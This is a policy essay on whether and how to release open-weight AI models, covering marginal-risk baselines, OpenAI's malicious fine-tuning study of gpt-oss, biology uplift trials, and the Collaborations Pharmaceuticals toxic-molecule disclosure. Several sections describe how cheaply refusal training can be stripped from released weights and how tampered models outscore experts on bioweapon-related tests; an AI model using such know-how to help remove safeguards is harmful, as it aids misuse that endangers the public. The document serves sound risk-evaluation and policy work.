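This is a serious argument against leaving the strongest models permanently in a few hands, but a much weaker reason to publish a particular model on a particular day. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them, and maintainers already have a long backlog of repairs. If both sides get the same tool at the same time, attackers may well do better until maintainers catch up on repairs.

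Zuckerberg's own proposals seem to accept this. He wants companies to give the government early versions of new models, before training has finished, so that it can repair critical systems. He also says that society must always ensure that defenders have more power and resources than attackers, and he expects defenders to sometimes have more advanced models. His plan relies on defenders being ahead rather than on everyone being equal, which is a reason to give defenders a head start before publishing the weights.

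His argument is harder to apply to biology, because the human body can't be updated like software. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, that governments should concentrate on controlling physical materials, and that companies should keep reducing the risk in their models. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, but a company cannot undo the most important part of it, the decision to publish the weights, once they are out.

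Tse and colleagues reach a different conclusion, though they list the spread of power among the main benefits of open weights. They recommend suspending a release when the model crosses a "red line", an unacceptable outcome in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. They work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights, so they are not defending a closed business model.

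Their threshold depends on society as well as on the model. A release becomes unacceptable when it creates more exposure than society can absorb, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once defences improve. They cite the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of a middle course. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, then access widened and an API followed, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations finished.

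On cybersecurity, the two sides disagree largely about timing. Both expect capable models to help defenders, but they differ over how long defenders need the models before others get them. The disagreement about biological weapons is deeper. Anyone who wants to spread the ability to make them has to explain how that would protect the victims. Zuckerberg's answer relies on other measures, such as controlling materials and developing cures faster.

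### What the US government concluded in 2024, and what has changed

The US government had considered open weights two years earlier. President Biden asked the Commerce Department for a report, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments before publishing *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It left developers free to keep publishing weights for the time being, but recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

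NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded each of three others: the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from model weights already in circulation. It wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it explicitly denied that this made it wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. Companies that use marginal risk to justify a release are therefore taking the idea further than NTIA did.

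Several of the facts behind NTIA's conclusion have changed. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Tests in 2025 were inconclusive, so that finding is no longer reassuring. NTIA also suggested that these models might merely continue an existing trend towards cheaper and easier cyberattack tools, which looks like an understatement after Claude Mythos Preview.

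The gap between closed and open models has also shrunk. NTIA asked the government to track how long abilities take to spread from closed models to open ones, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. If the same is true of finding software flaws, people will be able to download a model as good at it as Mythos Preview by about spring 2027. This gives governments and software makers a rough deadline for preparing, since tests of the best closed models show what open ones will probably be able to do next.

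One of NTIA's warnings still applies. Most research examines models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release. Waiting for proof of harm is sensible when the maker can recall the product, but released weights can't be recalled, so the proof can only inform decisions about later models.

### How small additions become a large one

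Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable. A company can therefore get every comparison right and still contribute to a serious problem.

Some invented numbers show how quickly this happens. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success, and each new open-weight model raises that chance by 10% over its level after the previous release. After eight releases, the chance has more than doubled, to about 10.7% (5% × 1.1^8).

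| Releases so far | Attacker's chance of success | Added by the latest release (percentage points) | Added since the start (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 5.50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6.05% | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 7.32% | 0.67 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 8.86% | 0.81 | 3.86 |
| 8 | 10.72% | 0.97 | 5.72 |

Now suppose companies refuse to publish any model that adds more than one percentage point to the success rate of attacks. All eight models pass if companies compare each one with the model before it, but the second release already fails if they compare it with the starting point. With 1,000 attempts a year, comparing with the previous model allows about 107 successful attacks, while comparing with the starting point keeps the number to about 55.

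The rule is also easy to evade. A ninth release would add 1.07 points and fail even the lenient comparison, but a company could split the improvement into two releases of about half a point each. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from Krueger's newsletter The Real AI, makes this objection and adds that the number of companies matters. If ten developers each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, although no single increase looks alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also calls making each open release depend on a comparison with the last a "slippery slope".

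For simplicity, the example assumes that attackers benefit from every model and that defences stand still. Real defences may improve fast enough to cancel some or all of the increase, but a company that only compares each model with its predecessor would not notice if they didn't.

### What each baseline commits a company to

A fixed baseline, such as the world before modern AI, could address this problem, but it ignores what attackers already have. In the invented example, a company that withholds the eighth model leaves the attacker's chance at 9.74%, not 5%. It gives up all the benefits of publishing and reduces the danger by less than one percentage point. Blaming that company for the full 5.72-point increase would therefore be unfair.

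This reply is correct about the effect of one decision, but it fails as a general policy because everyone can say the same, a point Shevlane and Dafoe made about published research. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They warn that the least responsible developer would set the standard for everyone.

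| Baseline | What the company compares | What the choice commits it to |
|---|---|---|
| The world without modern AI | The model against search engines, books and ordinary software | Withholding a model that exceeds the limit, even when rivals have published similar ones |
| The models of a fixed year, such as 2023 | The model against what existed then | The same, after accepting whatever risk had built up by that year |
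| The company's own previous model | The new version against the last one | Allowing any series of sufficiently small steps |
| The most dangerous model now available | The model against its worst competitor | Letting the least careful developer decide what is acceptable |

A baseline without AI is practical, at least for some threats. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one for several kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware against small companies. It estimates the risk first assuming that AI gives attackers no significant benefit, then assuming that all attackers make full use of it, and takes the difference. These are estimates, not measurements, but the baseline stays the same when a new model comes out.

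*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed companies' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use for measuring added risk. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published policies in October 2025 referred in some way to competitors' models. Meta's policy of February 2025 placed a model in its most serious category only if a catastrophe would not happen "without this particular model". Read literally, this could keep two equally dangerous models out of that category, because neither is necessary for the catastrophe once the other exists.

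OpenAI's policy of April 2025 was more careful. It let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. That last condition makes sense for a hosted model but is much less useful for published weights, because users can remove the extra protection.

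A company could avoid much of this confusion by publishing two figures: how much danger its model adds to that from models already available, and how much the total danger has risen since a fixed date. The first figure better shows what withholding the model would achieve. If the first is small but the second is too large, no single company can solve the problem by withholding its model, and only a limit that binds all the leading developers would stop the total from rising further.

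## Measuring what misusers could do with released weights

Both figures depend on an estimate of what misusers could do with the model. Companies base that estimate mostly on tests before release, and for open weights the result depends heavily on which version of the model they test.

### Three versions of one model

A developer can test the model as shipped, with its trained refusals in place, or a version that no longer refuses. To estimate the worst case, it can instead train the model further for harmful ability, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning.

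A model's test scores can differ widely before and after malicious fine-tuning. One of OpenAI's tests consists of long written questions about creating biological threats, on which human experts score about 20%. The shipped version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts. The zero is accurate only for people who use the model without modifying it.

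People who download a model's weights don't have to keep its safeguards. Refusals in the released model still matter for ordinary users and for companies that build products on it, but a claim about deliberate misuse needs a test of the model without safeguards or after harmful training. The first test shows what the model can already do, and the second shows what a capable person could add. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers cannot assess the risks of a modified model.

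Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of text models from 2025 and found tests of a tampered model for only one, gpt-oss. The other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI left out self-improving AI, a third danger it tracks, because the model was not close to a worrying level and modest further training seemed unlikely to change that.

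"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch; someone who could would have little need for the release.

OpenAI first produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and lost no measurable general ability. It then trained one copy further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. For comparison, it tested three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss did no better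 than o3, it should also fall below that level.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between those two scores | About level with Kimi K2 |
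| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Solving problems in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the experts | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on practical know-how and lower on the other three tests, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the final version of the model, reports a higher score for o3 on practical know-how. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1.

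Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and both were competitive with the fine-tuned version. If OpenAI had decided whether to release gpt-oss before then, its comparison with other models would have made gpt-oss look like more of an advance in biological ability.

In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The fine-tuned model still scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking puzzles, and no model completed any of five simulated attacks on a network unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon on promising approaches. These August 2025 results are a poor guide to models released now, because within a year Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from the public over its skill at attacking software.

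Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available from open-weight models, without substantially advancing the frontier. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model did not reach "High", and the results contributed to the decision to release it. In the version for the ICLR machine-learning conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from release was limited. This is a stronger claim, because the tests measured ability rather than harm.

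OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models in its study, so it probably underestimated their worst case, which strengthens the finding that gpt-oss adds little. But it also used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try restoring the biological material it had filtered out of the training data. A real attacker might therefore get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Some margins of error were several percentage points wide, too wide to rank models with similar scores.

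### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft of the study to SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models), and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and a new test based on procedures not available online.

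OpenAI rejected three urgent requests. It declined to rerun every test with a stronger setup because it expected little improvement. It kept the test of errors in published procedures because dropping it would have left a gap, even though the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. It also declined to compare refusals in open and closed models because it expected to learn little.

METR (2025) was most concerned about a request for clear criteria on when a model counts as "High", which OpenAI only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had set biology thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on published procedures. The reassuring comparison with o3 may therefore have depended heavily on one test, and outsiders could not check how heavily.

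The review was also narrow by design. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 working days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model, or about better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request but says this did not change its conclusions.

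In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel objected that OpenAI had compared its model with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without external oversight. The reviewers improved the tests but had no say in the release, so the objection about oversight holds. The paper adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. OpenAI's study has gaps, but it gave outsiders far more to examine than these competitors did.

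### What knowledge benchmarks can rule out

Most of OpenAI's biology tests were knowledge benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same one on every new model and compare the scores.

Tests of biological knowledge were most useful for safety when models did badly, because a model that knew less than a working biologist was unlikely to be much help in making a weapon. In early 2025, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, so that reassurance was gone. But a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer.

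*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that current evaluations are better at flagging possible dangers than at providing assurance that a model is safe. It cites Anthropic, which admitted in February 2026 that even after extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

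### Trials with human participants

Uplift studies measure how much a model improves people's chance of completing a task compared with the tools they already have. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the term "uplift study" does not specify a study's design or exactly what the researchers are estimating. In the usual design, one group can use AI models, a control group cannot, and both attempt the same task. What the result means depends on which tools the control group has, how realistic the task is, and what counts as success.

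Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both could search the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who was in which group.

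Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

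Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the increase. A null result is strong evidence of safety only if the study would probably have detected an increase large enough to worry about. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a much smaller increase would be worrying, and a trial with 153 people would almost certainly miss it.

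Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of its members completed the cell culture task, compared with 55.3% of the control group. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

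Several earlier null results came from even smaller studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with 15 teams, one with 30 experts, and a laboratory study with eight people. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

AI made a much bigger difference on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so novices may improve further as they learn to use the models. However, only ten participants did the written tests, and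 everyone knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The two studies' results may differ because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better models may not help much if participants lacked hands-on skill, but each new model can reduce the problem of wrong advice. The null result from 2025 is therefore weaker evidence about a model released today.

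Researchers can separate these explanations only if they record what went wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants directly while they work, both to keep them safe and to collect data.

The choice of control group also affects what a trial measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small pre-release trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. This measures how much more Beam helps than a model people can already use, but not how much either model helps compared with a search engine. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial also cannot show whether they would work.

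A good trial takes longer than most release schedules allow. METR (2026) published lessons from one of the organisers of the 153-person trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks for models released in between, but only for releases that a company can at least partly reverse, which excludes open weights.

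### How long safeguards and filtered data last

Current safeguards are not very hard to remove, which makes tests of the shipped model less informative. Casper and colleagues report that researchers who design tamper-resistant safeguards often claim they withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attack these safeguards, the best last for only several hundred training steps. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one step can involve many examples. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

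A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and the effect lasted through thousands of steps of further training. One filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

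OpenAI's filtering seems to have achieved much less. OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology collections, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data was not reduced in this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. They may be right, but the similar test results also mean that the filtering provided little protection.

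In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on biological data rather than ordinary text. In some cases, further training quickly restored the knowledge that developers had filtered out. The researchers concluded that filtering may not be enough by itself.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to last longer when it covers a whole field of science than when it covers a narrow topic. Filtering a whole field probably also makes the model less useful to honest scientists in that field. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information it is given later. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant text. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model without specialist knowledge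 searches for information as well as one with it. Until someone runs that test, a developer cannot assume that a filtered model with a web browser is safe.

### Attackers and tools that the tests leave out

Every misuse test assumes some kind of attacker, whether or not the developer describes one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by six attributes before testing begins. Judged by these attributes, the two most detailed studies assumed very different attackers.

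| Attribute | Attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Participant in the laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Expert in training AI models | Ordinary user with four hours of instruction |
| Knowledge of the field | Able to collect specialist data | Two weeks of relevant laboratory experience at most |
| Organisation | Not stated | Works alone |
| Infrastructure | Strong system for training models | Fully equipped laboratory, provided by the researchers |
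| Money | Seven-figure computing budget | Materials provided |
| Time | Not stated | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |

Neither study covers a novice using a model that a well-funded team has already trained for harm and published, which is a realistic scenario with open weights. OpenAI measured what such a model knows, and Hong and colleagues measured what novices can do with ordinary models, but the results cannot simply be added together.

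Companies' safety policies are often vague about attackers. The same work examined the policies of twelve developers. The start-up Magic described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others described attackers only as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and several did not describe them. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing on the subject, although they have the least control over their models after release.

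The number of attempts a test allows can change its result. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws may be able to tolerate that many failures, while someone breaking into a live network would risk discovery. A score based on 12 attempts, the number OpenAI used, may underestimate the danger from a patient attacker.

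Attackers will also have better tools later. In earlier cybersecurity research, dividing a job among several copies of a model improved results, but OpenAI used simpler tools. It also did not test gpt-oss in combination with other models, although an attacker could use a stronger hosted model for parts of a job. As training gets cheaper, more people will be able to afford what cost seven figures in 2025.

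Published weights do not change, so their developer can repeat the worst-case tests every year with newer tools and lower assumed costs. The results would come too late to affect the release, but defenders could use them to see which attacks have become easier since then.

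## Whether a company should speak publicly about misuse

Test results help defenders only if the company shares them. Even a company that withholds its model may know about a danger that other companies' models will soon pose. But a warning to defenders can also inform attackers.

### The case for disclosure

The argument for speaking publicly has four premises:

1. The developer knows more than anyone else about how people could misuse its model.
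2. Users, defenders and governments can prepare only for dangers they know about.
3. Outsiders can check a company's reasons only if they can see them.
4. A company that stays silent leaves other people to pay for what it knew.

The developer's knowledge advantage is greatest before release, when only its staff and invited testers have used the model. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) relayed an Axios report, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. The public can't judge whether those employees are right. Once a company publishes the weights, outsiders can run their own tests, but they start later and don't know what the company has already found.

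A warning helps people prepare only if it contains something they didn't already know. Shevlane and Dafoe note that warnings are redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, and much more valuable when it has many hidden ones. A company that announces its chatbot can write spam tells people nothing new. A less obvious danger came to light in 2001, when Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and some experts thought the paper should never have been published. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), others thought it had helped by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

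The same review shows why outsiders need to check alarming claims. In 2013, researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the earlier findings, including the claim about antitoxins. The researchers had apparently tried to act responsibly, but their secrecy made the mistake harder to find. A company that says only that its model is dangerous, or only that it is safe, could also make its errors harder to find.

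When a company stays silent about misuse, the people harmed are usually not its customers. The company gets the revenue and reputation from a release, while fraud victims bear the losses. Businesses that build on the model can also suffer, because they may leave out a filter they would have added if they had known about a weakness. Lewis and colleagues add that withholding information makes accidental misuse by well-meaning people more likely.

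These premises show that the company should tell someone, but not that it should tell the public. A software maintainer can fix a flaw after a private email, and an auditor can check a test under a confidentiality agreement. The company has to speak publicly when it cannot identify the people who need the warning, as is usually the case with downloadable weights. It should also publicly explain its decision to release the model, because private reviewers need its permission to publish what they find. METR, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account of the gpt-oss review.

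### Information hazards

Disclosure can also show attackers what works. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom included both specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, and general ideas that a skilled person could work out in detail. He also argued that drawing attention to something already public can add risk, because it can help an attacker find the promising options among countless others.

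This last danger, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard, matters most for companies' public statements. Even if a company publishes no instructions, a list of the worst things its model can do shortens an attacker's search. Lewis and colleagues report that American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. The fact that something is already on the internet is therefore a poor reason to repeat it. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) leaves out citations to public sources because each citation does little harm but many together make dangerous details easy to find.

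How much an attacker gains from a public statement depends on what the company reveals. If a company says its model outscored most virologists on a test, an attacker learns which model might be useful, but no virology. Knowing which model to use matters most when its weights are published, because the attacker can download it.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, as when *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues consider late attempts at suppression particularly counterproductive, since a public row about whether to publish reveals to attackers which methods the experts fear.

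There is also reason to be suspicious of people who say that outsiders can't be trusted with information. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on officials whose power comes from their access to secrets. AI companies have an additional motive for secrecy, because withholding information for safety may also keep it from competitors. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist. A company that wants to withhold information should at least be able to explain what kind of attacker would gain from it, and how.

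### The charge that warnings are marketing

Since OpenAI withheld GPT-2, critics have accused AI companies of using warnings about their products to advertise them. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about human extinction also promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. Customers and investors may well take a claim that a model is too dangerous to release as a sign that it is better than anything on the market.

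A company can profit from a true warning, so the profit motive doesn't settle whether to believe it. It is more useful to ask whether anyone could prove the warning wrong. A statement like "Our models may pose serious risks" is too vague to disprove, but a score on a named test, for a named version of the model, can embarrass the company if somebody else gets a different result. The employees' doubts that Raw Story described are some evidence that the worry is sincere, because a company is unlikely to advertise through anonymous remarks to a reporter, but they are much weaker evidence that the worry is correct.

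Dismissing all warnings about misuse as hype also rewards companies for staying silent. A company that tests its model and reports bad results will seem more boastful than a competitor that never ran the tests.

### Speculation, lawsuits and boilerplate

A long list of imagined harms can mislead lawmakers even if the company is sincere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this complaint for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, shortly after Meta's first LLaMA model leaked. People had been predicting a wave of malicious use for years, but Narayanan and Kapoor could find no documented case involving language models apart from one research study. They urged particular caution when companies make unsupported claims about misuse to argue for keeping models proprietary, since those companies have an obvious interest in making such claims.

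By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had found many documented scams and instances of blackmail, so cases of misuse are no longer lacking. The complaint about evidence still holds. To address it, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies that host language models to publish audits of how people had used and abused them. A short account of what a company has tested or observed is more useful to lawmakers than a long list of misuses it can imagine. A company that releases open weights can report its tests, but it has little usage of its own to audit.

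A company's lawyers will probably worry about lawsuits, because a written admission that a model can help criminals could be used by anyone who sues after a crime and quoted by journalists. But a court may order the company to hand over its test results even if it never published them. If that happens, a company that warned people will usually look better than one that knew and said nothing. This argument is weaker for a company that has run no tests, because it has no results to hand over. Fear of lawsuits can therefore discourage testing as well as disclosure, and a company's sense of responsibility may not be enough to overcome that fear.

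If companies can choose their own wording, many will probably meet a requirement to discuss misuse with boilerplate such as "Users could misuse this model," which is true of every model and helps nobody. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) cites research showing that voluntary disclosures about cybersecurity are often incomplete, and that formal reporting frameworks can make them more specific. The risk of boilerplate is therefore a reason to set requirements for what a statement must contain, rather than to prefer silence, which is at least as uninformative.

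### A drug company's warning about its own software

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, had to weigh most of these considerations with little guidance. It uses AI to look for new medicines, often for rare diseases. The Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited it to speak at a 2021 conference about how such AI could be misused. In the paper that followed, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (reprinted by Ekins), the company's scientists admitted that they had never considered misuse before, despite decades of using computers to improve health.

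Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, used the company's software to design toxic molecules instead of medicines. By the next day it had generated about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The two scientists did not make or test any of the molecules, or investigate whether anyone could make the new ones.

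Ekins and Urbina considered deleting everything and saying nothing. In Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Ekins explained that other people could do what they had done, or might already have done it, so the field needed to know. Urbina said he feared that "we could inspire instead of prevent". They decided to announce the problem without the specifics, first at the conference and then in a March 2022 comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which they wrote with two experts on weapons and misuse.

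Several people outside the company influenced what was published. According to Ekins, the Spiez Laboratory approved the text before the authors submitted it. They had already left out sensitive details, and the editor and reviewers made them cut more. The reviewers could see details of the method that readers could not. The process took five months, and then the journal accidentally published the comment before telling the authors. Ekins recalled in *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* that they learned of it from blogs.

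The public learned that ordinary drug-design software could produce such results, roughly how little effort it took, and what the researchers thought the industry should do about it. The company withheld the molecules and the details of the method. Urbina kept the list encrypted on a computer with no internet connection. Strangers emailed to ask for it, as did White House staff after the researchers briefed them by video call. Ekins refused them all. He told Radiolab that chemists would try to work out which molecules were easiest to make, and that he did not want to be responsible for that.

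Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the researchers' "ethical intuition was exactly right" when they stopped, because once they had shown a potential threat, they had a duty not to take it further. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, found the paper a little too alarmist. She compared the list to the ingredients of a cake that only an outstanding chef with a full kitchen could bake.

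The sharpest criticism came from von Csefalvay (2022), who argued in *A different shade of grey* that anyone in computational chemistry already knew their tools could do this, that weapon makers did not need new agents when the old ones worked, and that frightening headlines could lead to rules that hampered research without stopping a determined state. *Virologist Opinions* (2025) raises a similar concern about badly designed rules for AI in biology. It also notes that the US policy of May 2024 on risky biological research said little about work done only on computers, which suggests that alarm had not led to much hasty regulation of that work.

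Von Csefalvay is probably right that the answer would have been obvious to specialists who thought about the question, but the company's own scientists had not, and other drug firms may not have either. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the paper as a "wake-up call" to those firms. The paper also gave the idea to attackers who had never considered it, but they still faced the long and difficult work of making a weapon. *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025) argued that AI makes chemical attacks "marginally but consequentially more probable", which is reason enough to warn the people who run such software. Publishing the warning was therefore defensible, and the company was clearly right to withhold the molecules.

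But the public claim should have been narrower. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the software and how many candidates it would produce. The experiment did not show that the new molecules were toxic, because nobody had made them. Most readers of a headline about 40,000 deadly molecules would miss that distinction.

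Ekins's refusal to give the list to the White House is harder to judge. Von Csefalvay expected existing antidotes to work just as well against new agents of the same type. If so, defenders would have gained little from the list, and refusing was sensible. But Ekins refused because sharing it felt wrong, and an independent chemical weapons laboratory would have been better able to judge whether the molecules had any defensive value.

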